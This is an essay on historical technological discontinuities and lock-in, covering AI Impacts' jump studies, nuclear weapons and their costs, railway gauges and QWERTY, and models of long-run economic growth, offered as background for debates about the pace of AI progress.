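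People value most technologies for several qualities, and jumps are more common in individual qualities than in overall value. AI Impacts found an average of 4.6 jumps per trend in those that measured a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, and 0.7 per trend in the others. It found none in the three trends that came closest to measuring overall value, such as the real price of books, although those were the hardest to measure.

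A calculation with invented numbers shows why this might happen. Suppose a machine has ten parts that cost the same, and each normally becomes 3% cheaper every year. An inventor then cuts the cost of one part by 90%. That equals about 76 years of normal progress for that part, but the whole machine becomes only 9% cheaper, which equals about three years of progress.

In *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, a debate about AI with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives another reason to expect smooth progress. He argues that a large improvement usually takes a lot of work, and that more people work on a problem when the rewards are greater, so people in a large industry have usually found the easy improvements already. Yudkowsky replies that 20 or 200 people are sometimes enough, and that a core research team often gains little from growing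 beyond about fifty. The rarity of jumps in overall value supports Christiano, but a team that discovers something nobody else has looked for could still get far ahead.

### How common jumps are

The 38 trends are a poor guide to technology in general because the researchers deliberately looked for jumps. They asked for examples on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty for them and searched for images of abrupt graphs. This gave them about ninety suggestions, and they investigated those with usable data. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* acknowledges that the sample is probably skewed heavily towards large jumps.

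Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained a clear jump worth at least a century of progress. AI Impacts treats this share as a loose upper bound for similar technologies, though it might be too low for some of them, since the researchers examined only part of the history of certain trends. Even in this sample, such jumps accounted for only about 14% of a trend's total progress on average.

Nuño Sempere, who had investigated ship sizes for comparison with AI Impacts' results, tried to avoid this bias. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors had presumably not chosen them for their jumps, and read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia. *Added techprior database* (Sempere, 2020) records his verdicts in a spreadsheet. The technologies include aviation, radar, condoms, roller coasters and perpetual motion machines.

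He thought 19 of the technologies had probably had a jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. He rated 12 of the actual or possible jumps as big, which gives a base rate of 24%. Even if all his judgements are right, the true share could be anywhere from about 14% to 37%, because the sample is only 50 technologies.

Sempere guessed that a third of the big jumps would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would leave four in 50, or 8%. His guess is plausible, because AI Impacts had already studied eight of his technologies and found jumps in three, but eight is a small sample. For the technologies that had a big jump, he estimated that it came an average of 88 years after 1750, or after the technology began if that was later. He inferred that if a technology has such a jump at some point, the chance of it happening in a given year is about 1%.

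When Sempere posted his table in reply to the debate between Christiano and Yudkowsky, one reader accepted 24% as a reasonable chance of a big jump at some point in a field's history, but thought a jump at one particular moment was much less likely. For example, if a technology has a 24% chance of a big jump spread evenly over a century, its chance in any given decade is about 2.7%.

Other objections concerned individual technologies. Sempere had listed the MOSFET, the kind of transistor that made integrated circuits practical, as a possible big jump. Readers replied that it was at first slower and less reliable than its rival, and that the number of computations a dollar could buy kept growing at almost the same rate when engineers invented it in 1959. Sempere also counted the rapid growth of the petroleum industry after 1850. But the use of almost any fuel will rise quickly when it replaces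 a worse one, even if people's ability to heat their homes improves only gradually.

These objections are hard to settle because Sempere did not always specify what had jumped. He had reason to rely on judgement, since a test that requires good data will miss jumps that nobody recorded well. AI Impacts, for example, does not count the fall in book prices after the invention of printing as a clear jump. His 24% is therefore best read as the share of technologies whose histories look abrupt to an informed reader, and the 8% as a rough guess at the share that would still look abrupt if measured.

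### The atomic bomb and the cost of explosives

Nuclear weapons produced the largest jump among the ten events. Engineers compare explosives by how many kilograms of TNT would release as much energy as one kilogram of the explosive. Over about a thousand years, this figure rose from around 0.5 to around 2. For the bomb the United States dropped on Nagasaki in August 1945, it was about 4,500. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that the jump equalled about seven thousand years of progress, or more than three thousand under other assumptions about the earlier trend.

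Physics explains most of the increase. An atomic bomb splits the nuclei of atoms, which releases vastly more energy from the same mass than rearranging the bonds between atoms, as chemical explosives do. Engineers also couldn't start with a tiny bomb and gradually enlarge it, because a nuclear chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material.

The idea of nuclear weapons also arrived late. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* points out that even most physicists had not thought them possible a few years earlier. Once the American government took the possibility seriously, it spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars on the Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* infers that the weapons were already worth building by the time anyone discovered they could be built. If scientists had understood fission decades earlier,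 the jump in energy per kilogram might have been just as large, but governments would have had more warning.

Explosive energy per dollar showed no comparable jump. The table gives AI Impacts' estimates, with the early prices converted to 2014 dollars.

| Explosive | Cost of energy equal to one ton of TNT |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | About $10,500 |
| Atomic bomb, 1946, cost of making one more | $16,800 |
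| Atomic bomb, 1946, including the cost of the project | $111,000 |
| American weapons planned in 2013 | $400 |

The third figure divides the cost of one bomb, about $335 million, by its yield of 20,000 tons. The fourth spreads about $20 billion over the nine bombs built by the end of the 1946 tests at Bikini Atoll. These estimates are weak, since the cost of a single bomb comes from an anecdote about a conversation before take-off. The prices of TNT and ammonium nitrate also leave out the casing and other parts of a finished bomb, so they understate the cost of conventional weapons. The true costs could easily differ by a factor of two or three, but explosive energy per dollar is very unlikely to have risen anywhere near as much as energy per kilogram, which rose a thousandfold.

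Energy is also an imperfect measure of how much a bomb destroys. As a rule of thumb, the area that a blast flattens grows with the two-thirds power of its energy, because a large bomb uses much of its energy hitting the centre far harder than is needed to destroy it. By this rule, a 20,000-ton explosion flattens about as much ground as 740 separate one-ton explosions, so a bomb of under five tonnes replaces at least 740 tonnes of ordinary bombs. That is still an enormous advance, but by a factor of about 160, compared with more than 2,000 for energy. Including damage from fire and radiation would change the comparison again.

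The cost figures fit the view that progress is smoothest on the measures people care about most. AI Impacts suggests this explanation cautiously, and one technology is not enough to confirm it.

### Arsenals that grew over decades

Nine bombs could ruin nine cities but could not destroy a country the size of the Soviet Union. The United States had about 300 nuclear weapons in 1950, about 18,600 in 1960 and a peak of about 31,000 in 1967, according to declassified government figures. Designers also made individual weapons more powerful. In 1952 the United States tested a hydrogen device with about 500 times the energy of the Nagasaki bomb, although it was far too heavy to use as a weapon.

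The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949 and eventually built an even larger arsenal. The world total peaked at about 70,000 weapons in the 1980s. By 2022 it had fallen to 12,705, according to Pearls and Irritations' *Ice age conditions after even “limited” nuclear war would starve billions* (2022). A single bomb could destroy a city from 1945, but the ability to destroy most of the cities in a large country took more than a decade to build. Governments later gave up most of the weapons but still know how to make them.

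The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years, but it could not prevent the Soviet Union from acquiring them. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. 80,000 Hours' *Nuclear weapons* emphasises deterrence: a state that attacks another nuclear power can expect devastating retaliation. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* also describes a nuclear taboo, the theory that leaders on both sides had serious humanitarian objections to using the weapons. Deterrence explains restraint between the superpowers well. The taboo helps explain why nuclear powers also held back against enemies without nuclear weapons, as the United States did in Vietnam, although the risk of drawing in an enemy's nuclear-armed ally mattered too.

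### Two close calls

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships found the Soviet submarine B-59 near Cuba and dropped small explosive charges to signal that it should surface. The Americans did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, later recalled that the exhausted captain thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo. In Orlov's account, other officers, including Vasili Arkhipov, helped calm the captain, and the submarine surfaced.

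The charges and the torpedo are well documented. The argument on board is less certain, because the evidence is mainly recollections from decades later, and other Soviet veterans doubted that the captain came close to firing.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched one missile, then several more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported a false alarm to his superiors. He later explained that a real attack would probably have involved far more missiles and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Investigators concluded that sunlight reflected from clouds had registered on the satellites as missile exhaust. Petrov had no authority to order a counterattack, so reporting an attack would not have led automatically to war. But Soviet leaders would have had a few minutes to decide whether to believe the report, at a time when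 relations with the United States were very poor.

Neither incident reveals the probability of war, but both show that peace depended partly on decisions by individuals with poor information. The size of the technological jump in 1945 could not have determined those decisions. It is also hard to judge how much the absence of a nuclear war shows about the danger, because nobody can observe the cases in which events went differently.

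### War or peace, and how many would die

A nuclear war either happens or does not, but the number of deaths could vary widely. In *Global food insecurity and famine*, published in *Nature Food*, Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022) examined six possible wars that would send between 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot from burning cities into the upper atmosphere. They combined models of the climate, major crops and fisheries to estimate how much food would remain after the soot spread around the world and blocked sunlight.

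One study estimates that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. It assumes the 2010 world population of about 6.7 billion, so these are about 30% and 75% of humanity. According to Axios' *5 billion could starve to death* (2022), hunger would kill more people than the explosions.

The loss of food varies even more. Common Dreams (2022) reports that average global calorie production would fall by 7% after a war between India and Pakistan, and by 90% about four years after a war between the United States and Russia. The 7% is probably for a smaller war than the estimate of 2 billion deaths, since so small a loss would be unlikely to starve almost a third of the world.

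Any of these estimates could be far too high or too low. Nobody has observed the smoke from hundreds of cities burning at once, and the amount that would reach the upper atmosphere depends on how much there is to burn and how intensely it burns. The number of deaths would also depend on whether governments shared food or kept it for their own citizens, though Xia and colleagues expect measures such as reducing food waste to help only a little.

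Even the largest of these wars would leave more than a billion survivors on the study's central estimate, so it would not by itself cause human extinction. Whether those survivors could rebuild is harder to determine and cannot be inferred from an estimate of famine deaths. The smallest war would produce a thirtieth as much soot and would probably leave most of humanity alive. Classifying outcomes only by whether nuclear war occurred would put both wars in the same category.

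## Railway gauges and other competing standards

A railway's gauge, the distance between its two rails, can take any value, yet eight gauges account for about 99% of the world's railways. Engineers chose most of them in the nineteenth century, often with little evidence about which was best. Gauge is a useful case for studying whether an early accident can fix a technology in one of a few distinct outcomes, because many regions settled on their gauges separately and left good records.

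### Two urns

Early accidents can have lasting effects when a technology has increasing returns, meaning that it becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. A railway, for example, benefits from using its neighbours' gauge because trains can then run straight through. But increasing returns lead to distinct outcomes only if they are strong enough, as two imaginary urns show.

The first urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. After 100 draws, the urn may hold any number of red balls from 1 to 101, each equally likely. As the draws continue, the share of red balls settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The early draws strongly affect that value, but the possible outcomes form a continuum.

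In the second urn, the chance of adding a colour rises more than in proportion to its share. Suppose that with r red balls and b blue balls, the chance of adding a red one is r²/(r² + b²). With 60 red and 40 blue, that chance is 69%, which tends to raise the red share. In the first urn it would be 60%, which on average leaves the share unchanged. In the second urn, one colour eventually makes up almost all the balls, though nobody can predict which. Starting from one ball of each colour, the first colour drawn is the only one ever added in 54% of runs.

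### Arthur's model of competing technologies

Economists had long known that increasing returns could let one firm dominate a market, but they could not determine which firm. Alfred Marshall speculated in 1890 that it would be whichever firm got a good start, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) treated adoption as a random process, much like drawing from an urn, and showed that small chance events can lock an economy into one technology. Lock-in means that a choice becomes very hard or impossible to reverse because later choices build on it.

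The economic historian Douglas Puffert gives a simple version of the model in *Path Dependence*. Half the adopters prefer technology A and half prefer B. At the start, each person's favourite is worth 10 to them and the other is worth 8. Every adoption of a technology raises its value to the next adopter by 0.1.

At first, everyone chooses the technology they prefer, so the lead depends on who happens to arrive. Once A is more than 20 adoptions ahead, its advantage in numbers is worth more than 2, and from then on even people who would have preferred B choose A. If the two kinds of adopter arrive in random order, one technology gets this far ahead after about 440 adoptions on average. The market can still be almost evenly divided at that point. For example, if A has 230 adoptions and B has 210, one more adopter who prefers A is enough to make everyone afterwards choose A.

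The result depends on returns continuing to increase. If each technology stopped gaining value after its first ten adoptions, neither could gain an advantage of more than 1 from having more adopters. That is too little to outweigh people's preferences, so both would remain in use.

### How a mining gauge spread

George Stephenson worked on early steam locomotives near Newcastle, where the rails of some coal lines lay 4 feet 8 inches apart. When he built the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830, he added half an inch to this gauge to give the wheels more room. A rival team had proposed 5 feet 6 inches for the same railway. Puffert (2001), in *Path Dependence in Spatial Networks*, calls Stephenson's involvement the most crucial chance event in the history of gauge.

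Engineers elsewhere treated the Liverpool and Manchester as a model of good practice. Stephenson introduced the gauge to Belgium, and France, Austria and several German and Italian states adopted it in the 1830s. New lines that joined an existing railway nearly always copied its gauge, whatever their engineers preferred.

Isambard Kingdom Brunel chose a gauge of 7 feet for the Great Western Railway, west of London. He thought fast, powerful trains needed the width, and he expected his network to exchange little traffic with others. It exchanged more than he expected, and by 1845 the need for passengers and goods to change trains where the gauges met had become a public issue. A parliamentary commission found that the broad gauge allowed higher speeds but favoured the Stephenson gauge, which most lines already used. The Gauge Act of 1846 then required new passenger lines in Great Britain to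 use the Stephenson gauge, with exceptions mainly for the Great Western's territory. The Great Western converted its own lines between 1868 and 1892.

### Two days in the American South

In the 1860s, North America had nine regions with their own standard gauge. Some of these standards had trivial origins. In *The Standardization of Track Gauge on North American Railways, 1830-1890*, Puffert recounts how the promoters of an Ohio railway bought a surplus locomotive, reportedly because they liked its whistle, and built their track to fit it. Other lines connected to theirs, and the gauge spread through most of the state.

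In 1865, a train starting from an average point on the North American network could reach only 18% of the track without meeting a different gauge. This share rose to 42% in 1870 and 90% in 1890. As more grain travelled by rail from the Midwest to the coast, transferring it between gauges became more expensive. Some companies merged into long-distance systems, and others paid a neighbour to add a third rail so that trains of both gauges could use the same line.

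The South still used mostly 5-foot track in 1885. Southern railways stopped their trains and, from the early hours of 31 May 1886, narrowed 13,000 miles of track in about 36 hours (Gross 2019, *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility*). They chose 4 feet 9 inches, close enough to the Stephenson gauge for trains to use both. The share of southern track compatible with the rest of the country rose from 29% in 1885 to 92% in 1887.

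The conversion took two days, but the railways had spent months preparing for it, and two large lines had already converted in 1881 and 1885. Most of the railways involved belonged to a cartel that fixed freight prices. Gross argues that the cartel gave them a way to coordinate and to recover the cost, which was at least $1.2 million. On shorter routes between northern ports and southern cities, the railways' share of freight rose from 40% to 56% as freight shifted from steamships. But prices hardly changed, and total freight grew no faster on the routes that should have benefited most.

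### The gauges that remain

Puffert gives these shares of the world's railways in 2000:

| Gauge | Main places | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 4 ft 8½ in (1,435 mm) | Most of Europe, North America, China | 58.2% |
| 5 ft (1,524 mm) | Former Soviet Union, Finland, Mongolia | 12.8% |
| 3 ft 6 in (1,067 mm) | Southern Africa, Japan, parts of Australia | 9.0% |
| 1,000 mm | East Africa, South-East Asia, parts of India | 8.8% |
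| 5 ft 6 in (1,676 mm) | India, Pakistan, Argentina, Spain and Portugal | 7.0% |
| 2 ft 6 in (762 mm) | Parts of China and India | 1.7% |
| 5 ft 3 in (1,600 mm) | Ireland, parts of Australia and Brazil | 1.2% |
| 3 ft (914 mm) | Colombia, Guatemala | 0.6% |

Rail Cargo Group's *Standard gauge* still ranks the Russian gauge, now 1,520 mm, as the second largest network, so the order of the top two has not changed. The other shares have probably shifted, because China has built a great deal of standard-gauge track since 2000 and India has converted much of its metre-gauge network to its own broad gauge.

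Russia and Spain chose wide gauges in the late 1830s and 1840s because their engineers thought these were more advanced. Puffert cites research that contradicts the popular story that Russia wanted to keep out invading armies. Neither country exchanged much rail traffic with the centre of Europe until its own network was large. By then conversion was expensive, and one estimate for Spain was $5 billion.

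The usual result is therefore one main gauge within a region and several gauges across the world. To study why, Puffert simulated 256 railway lines on a grid, with two gauges to choose from. Each line's choice depended on its engineers' opinion and the benefit of matching other lines, and a line could later pay to convert. If only the engineers' opinions had mattered, each gauge would almost always have ended with between 44% and 56% of the lines. With the benefit of matching included, 79% of 1,600 runs ended with a single gauge everywhere. The distribution of each gauge's share across runs was bimodal, with most runs near 0% or 100%.

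When conversion was free, every run ended with one gauge, but when it cost 50% more than in the basic version, only 47% did. In one set of runs, the first lines all used the broad gauge, and then engineers came to strongly prefer the narrow one. The narrow gauge ended up with an average of 57% of all lines if opinion changed after 64 lines, but only 28% if it changed after 72.

The simulation leaves out mountains, cities and borders, so its percentages do not apply to any real continent. But it does explain how the same process can produce one standard in North America and lasting variety elsewhere. A single line almost always has one gauge, but a country can have a mixture, as India and Australia do, and no gauge accounts for nearly all of the world's track.

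### Whether lock-in preserves inferior technology

Distinct outcomes can be almost equally good. Most railway engineers would choose a gauge somewhat wider than Stephenson's if they could start again, but Puffert reports that they expect only a small gain from the extra width. Railways have borne higher costs from using several gauges than from using the wrong one.

Arthur argued that lock-in could also be inefficient. In another example that Puffert reproduces, technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 0.1 with each adoption, while B starts at 4 but gains 0.3. Each adopter chooses A because it is worth more at the time. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 if they had all chosen it instead.

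The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis reply that an owner of B could profit by preventing this. With these numbers, the owner would have to pay the first twenty adopters a total of about 63 to choose B, and could recover that sum by charging roughly the next twenty adopters. The reply is sound if B has an owner who can foresee its later value. But nobody owned the idea of a 5-foot-6-inch gauge, and few early railway builders foresaw long-distance networks.

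The standard example in this dispute is the QWERTY keyboard, which the economic historian Paul David made famous in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). In Puffert's summary of the argument, the designers chose the layout partly to stop an early typewriter from jamming, and that machine soon went out of use. But schools and manuals first taught eight-finger touch-typing on QWERTY. Offices bought QWERTY machines because trained typists were available, which led more people to learn the layout. The Dvorak layout of the 1930s, which David considered superior, never gained more than a small following.

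In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) found almost no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. They showed that the experiments most favourable to Dvorak were unreliable, and they cited other studies that put Dvorak's advantage at about 2–6%. The ergonomics expert Donald Norman later estimated it at about 10%.

The size of that advantage matters because relearning takes time. If retraining takes 100 hours, a typist who becomes 2% faster needs about 5,100 hours of typing to recover the time, while one who becomes 10% faster needs about 1,100. Puffert accepts Liebowitz and Margolis's conclusion that switching would not be worthwhile, which makes QWERTY a poor example of a market failure. This conclusion does not refute David's account of how QWERTY became the standard, because a layout can succeed because of an early accident and still not be worth replacing.

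Neither side has settled whether such an accident decided the contest. Liebowitz and Margolis point out that manufacturers competed vigorously and could have taught typists on their own layouts, but do not show that manufacturers did so when QWERTY was becoming dominant.

Laboratory evidence gives the sceptics some support. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes an experiment by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan in which participants never remained stuck with an inferior product. But a laboratory market cannot reproduce decades of investment in track or training, so the result applies best to products that people can easily abandon.

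### What would show that lock-in is costly

To establish costly lock-in, researchers need to show that a better alternative's benefits exceed the full cost of switching, including the cost of getting everyone to switch together. They also need to explain what kept the people who would gain from arranging the switch. The case is stronger if users switch soon after someone removes that obstacle.

Britain's small coal wagons come closer to meeting these conditions than QWERTY does. According to Puffert, the historian Peter Scott estimated that larger, modern wagons under the railways' control would have cut operating costs by about 56% and earned society a return of about 24%. The railways would have saved little until they had replaced most of the wagons, many of which belonged to collieries. Regulations required the railways to carry the old wagons or compensate their owners. The wagons were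 replaced only after the government nationalised the railways and the coal industry in the late 1940s.

Van Vleck had earlier defended the small wagons because they allowed small deliveries and saved on road haulage, but Scott found that few customers benefited. He did not calculate whether the savings would have justified the cost of changing the regulations and the ownership, so even this case is not quite proven.

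### What undoes lock-in

Converters allow incompatible systems to work together. At the edge of the American South, steam hoists lifted railway cars so that workers could change the wheels underneath. Each car took only a few minutes, but a yard needed acres of spare wheel sets. Gross notes that the mismatched cars also damaged the track and could tip over on curves. A good converter can also delay standardisation by making incompatibility tolerable. On the Erie Railroad in New York state, however, a third rail helped standardisation by letting more than twenty branch companies convert when it suited them. Software now lets typists switch a keyboard to the Dvorak layout at no cost, but they still have to relearn how to type.

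A central decision can solve the problem that no railway wants to convert alone. Parliament, merged American railway companies and the southern cartel all did this in different ways. In Australia, where separate colonies ran their own railways, New South Wales persuaded its neighbours to adopt 5 feet 3 inches in the early 1850s, then changed its chief engineer and switched to the Stephenson gauge. Victoria had already ordered equipment and asked the British colonial administration to intervene, but it refused. Puffert reports that fixing the mismatch would have cost at most £20,000 in 1853 and £12.1 million in 1913. This is an example of hysteresis, since the cost of undoing the choice rose more than six hundredfold. The national government sponsored standard-gauge routes between the state capitals from 1957 to 1982.

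A new technology can make the old standard irrelevant or give people a chance to choose again. Lorries replaced many of Europe's narrow-gauge farm railways. Japan, whose main network uses a gauge of 3 feet 6 inches, built its high-speed lines to the Stephenson gauge from 1964, and Spain later did the same. Both countries gained faster trains but also a new break of gauge within their borders.

In the 1970s and 1980s, VHS displaced Sony's Betamax as the main home video format, partly because early Betamax tapes were too short to record a whole American football game. Film rental shops then stocked more titles for the leading format, which strengthened its position until discs replaced tape. DVD manufacturers had agreed on a common format from the start, so buyers did not have to guess which one would last.

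## Industrialisation and the gap between rich and poor countries

Railways were one part of industrialisation, the largest technological transition for which economists have usable figures. People often picture industrialisation as a sudden break that divided the world into rich and poor countries. Whether the break was sudden and whether it divided the world are separate questions, because Britain could have industrialised gradually while the world still split into two groups, or suddenly while every other country followed within a few decades.

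### Britain's take-off, revised

In 1960 the economic historian Walt Rostow called the start of industrial growth a "take-off" and dated Britain's to 1783–1802. Soon afterwards, Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published estimates that fitted this view, with income per person growing by about 1.1% a year between 1780 and 1801 and 1.6% between 1801 and 1831.

In the 1980s Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley cut these figures by about two-thirds, and Crafts's estimates for the same two periods were about 0.35% and 0.5%. Cotton and iron had grown very quickly, but they were a small part of the economy, and earlier researchers had given them too much weight, which inflated their estimates of total growth. For example, if one industry grows by 6% a year and everything else by 0.5%, total growth is about 1.9% when that industry makes up a quarter of the economy, but about 1% when it makes up a tenth.

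British income per person doubled between 1780 and 1831 according to the older figures, but rose by about a quarter according to Crafts's. If income in 1831 was the same either way, Britons in 1780 must have been about 60% richer than the older figures implied, and much of the growth must have happened before 1780.

Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson objected in 1992 that national averages hide how radical the change was. A Lancashire mill town could be transformed within a generation while most British workers still farmed, built houses or made shoes by hand. Their objection is fair, but it concerns the scale at which change is measured and does not show that the national estimates are wrong.

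### Reading productivity from wages

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, start from wages and population, which they consider among the best-measured series for England between 1250 and 1870. With a fixed amount of land, each additional worker adds less to output than the one before, so wages fall as the population grows. In the simplest version of their model:

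log wage = constant + log productivity − 0.70 × log population

The researchers get the 0.70 from the Black Death by comparing wages and population in the 1340s with those in the 1360s. That figure implies that halving the population raises wages by about 62%, even if production methods don't improve.

England's population halved between 1300 and 1450, and wages rose. Wages fell again as the population recovered, and by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. This implies that productivity had not grown, because growth would have raised wages at the same population. During the seventeenth century wages and population began to rise together, which under the formula is possible only if productivity rose.

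Bouscasse and colleagues conclude that productivity growth was zero before 1600 and most likely began in 1600, though the date is uncertain. In the simple version of their model, the probability that growth began before the Civil War of the 1640s is 60%, and the probability that it began before the Glorious Revolution of 1688 is 73%.

The size of the later acceleration depends on what the model includes:

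| Version of the model | Productivity growth per decade, 1600 to about 1800 | Productivity growth per decade, from about 1810 |
|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 4% | 19% |
| With capital added | 3% | 16% |
| With land also becoming less important after 1760 | 2% | 5% |

The last row is their preferred estimate. Before steam power, people got most of their energy from land, through food, fodder and firewood. Coal greatly reduced this dependence on land. In the model, 10% more land would have raised output by about 5% in 1760 but only about 3% in 1860. Population growth therefore pulled wages down less than before, so the model can explain the rise in wages with less productivity growth.

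Whether Britain had a step change depends on this accounting choice. If land's importance is allowed to fall, productivity grows by 5% a decade, or about 28% over fifty years. This is a modest acceleration from the earlier rate of 2% a decade, which would have added about 10%. If land keeps its old importance, productivity more than doubles in the same fifty years, compared with about 16% at the earlier rate in that version. Output grew equally fast in both versions, so the escape from dependence on land was either part of the jump in productivity or a separate change that accompanied it.

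Wages suggest yet another date. Building workers earned slightly less in 1800 than in 1730 because the population was growing fast, and their real wages rose sharply only in the nineteenth century.

Other researchers disagree with these results in both directions. Stephen Broadberry and colleagues find slow growth in income per person from 1270, while a series by Gregory Clark shows productivity no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues assume that employers paid workers what their labour added to output. If lords and employers gradually lost the power to hold wages down, that change would appear in the model as productivity growth. Still, most estimates since the 1980s point to growth that built up over generations, though some individual inventions arrived abruptly.

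### Smooth acceleration

Economists similarly disagree about whether the world economy's growth, over a much longer period, sped up continuously or in a few distinct shifts. It must have sped up, because world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, while the earliest doublings perhaps took thousands of years.

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, gives a reason to expect continuous acceleration. His model assumes that a larger population produces more ideas, which everyone can use at once. It also assumes that, until recently, better technology led to a larger population rather than higher incomes, because the population grew until incomes fell back to subsistence.

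Let output be A × P^(1−c), where A is technology, P is population and c is land's share in production. If output per person always returns to the same level, P must be proportional to A^(1/c). If each person has the same chance of a useful idea, A grows at the rate kP, where k is a constant. Population then grows at the rate (k/c)P, so doubling the population doubles its growth rate.

Kremer also compared regions that had lost contact with one another when the seas rose after the last ice age. By 1500 the Old World, which had started with the most people, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. This order fits the idea that larger populations develop technology faster, but four regions are a small sample, and a larger landmass also has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate.

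Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, applies a more general formula to world output, y:

growth rate of y = s × y^B

Here s is a constant. If B is 0, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same amount of time. If B is above 0, each doubling takes 1/2^B as long as the one before. Kremer's estimates of B for population ranged from about 1.0 to 1.2. Roodman's preferred estimate for output since 10,000 BC is 0.55, and AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* gives a range equivalent to 0.5–0.75.

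If B is above 0, the doubling times shrink fast enough that their sum is finite, so the formula predicts infinite output at a definite date. Roodman takes this impossible result as a sign that the model leaves something out.

### Distinct phases

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) interprets the same history as a few long periods, each with its own steady growth rate. In his preferred version, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and it will double every 6.3 years once industry fully dominates.

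The table starts both readings at a doubling time of 900 years and follows them through the next doublings.

| Doubling | Smooth acceleration, B = 1 | Smooth acceleration, B = 0.55 | Within one of Hanson's phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 900 years | 900 years | 900 years |
| 2nd | 450 | 615 | 900 |
| 3rd | 225 | 420 | 900 |
| 4th | 113 | 287 | 900 |
| 5th | 56 | 196 | 900 |
| All later doublings together | 56 | 422 | No limit until a new phase begins |

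Hanson models the total output of two phases as (x^a + z^a)^(1/a), where x and z are the outputs of each phase. The change between phases is sharp when a is large, because total output follows whichever phase is bigger, and drawn out when a is small, because the two phases complement each other. He estimates a at 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for the arrival of industry.

The formula makes total growth a weighted average of the two phases' rates, so it also gives the length of each transition. The newer phase's weight takes about 2,400 years to rise from 10% to 90% for farming and about 430 years for industry. Measured in the newer phase's doubling times, however, the shift to industry is much longer, at almost 70 compared with fewer than three for farming. The industrial revolution was therefore gradual even in a theory built on distinct phases, and by Hanson's estimate industry's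 contribution did not overtake farming's until about 2020.

The number of phases also depends on the formula. When Hanson simply added the phases together, he needed four, including one with a doubling time of 58 years that he found hard to identify with anything. The two formulas fit about equally well, with average errors of 1.8% and 1.7%.

### Whether the early data can decide

Ben Garfinkel examined this evidence in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, an essay on the smooth reading. One of his main criticisms is that data from before the industrial revolution are too poor to show whether growth had been accelerating steadily or stayed low until a sudden rise. He thinks radiocarbon evidence suggests that farming brought separate accelerations in different regions. If growth did not follow the smooth curve, he thinks premodern growth was probably messy and hard to characterise,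 below some rough upper limit. That would not fit Hanson's phases either.

The way Roodman built his series supports the criticism. Most ancient population figures come from a few scholars who copied and adjusted one another's estimates. Roodman assumes everyone lived on $400 a year in 10,000 BC and earlier. For the years between the few later income estimates, he assumes income per person rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows world income per person falling between 1300 and 1400, although historians think incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death. Filling gaps in this way could easily remove sudden changes that happened.

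Roodman tested his results by raising or lowering all the early figures in proportion to their uncertainty, which is about 75% for AD 1. B stayed between 0.49 and 0.62, which is good evidence that growth accelerated overall. But the test moves neighbouring figures together, so it can't show whether the acceleration was smooth.

In the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman replies that Garfinkel mostly tests whether B equals 1, though whether it exceeds 0 matters more. He adds that judging how well a curve fits requires a precise account of the random errors, which few writers on the subject provide. He concedes that growth may have sped up in episodes. His model, when fitted to data up to 1700, gave only about a one in ten chance of output as high as that of 1820. In a reply on Cold Takes, *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky calls the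 past data a reasonable though ambiguous fit with accelerating growth.

Better data from recent decades cast doubt on both readings. Since 1960, output has repeatedly fallen below Roodman's predictions. Hanson's formula implies that output should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but it only doubled. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* reports that income per person in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant rate since 1900. A likely reason for the slowdown is that richer families have fewer children, so more output no longer leads to more people. Extending either curve to forecast growth under AI means assuming that something will restore the old feedback.

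### The great divergence

A trend can be smooth for the world as a whole even as countries diverge. Paul Bairoch estimated that around 1750, China and India together made more than half of the world's manufactured goods, and Britain made about 2%. By 1900, Britain's share was over 18%, while China's was about 6% and India's about 2%. Lant Pritchett estimated in 1997 that income per person in the richest country was about nine times that in the poorest in 1870, and 45 times in 1990. No usable records exist for the poorest countries of 1870, so he inferred their income from the minimum a population needs to survive.

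Historians still argue about when the gap opened. Kenneth Pomeranz argued in *The Great Divergence* (2000) that the richest part of China, the lower Yangzi valley, was about as well off as England until late in the eighteenth century. Later estimates by Broadberry and others put the start of the gap nearer to 1700. Pomeranz thinks England pulled ahead because coal and imports from the Americas relieved its shortage of land. Colonial conquest secured many of those imports.

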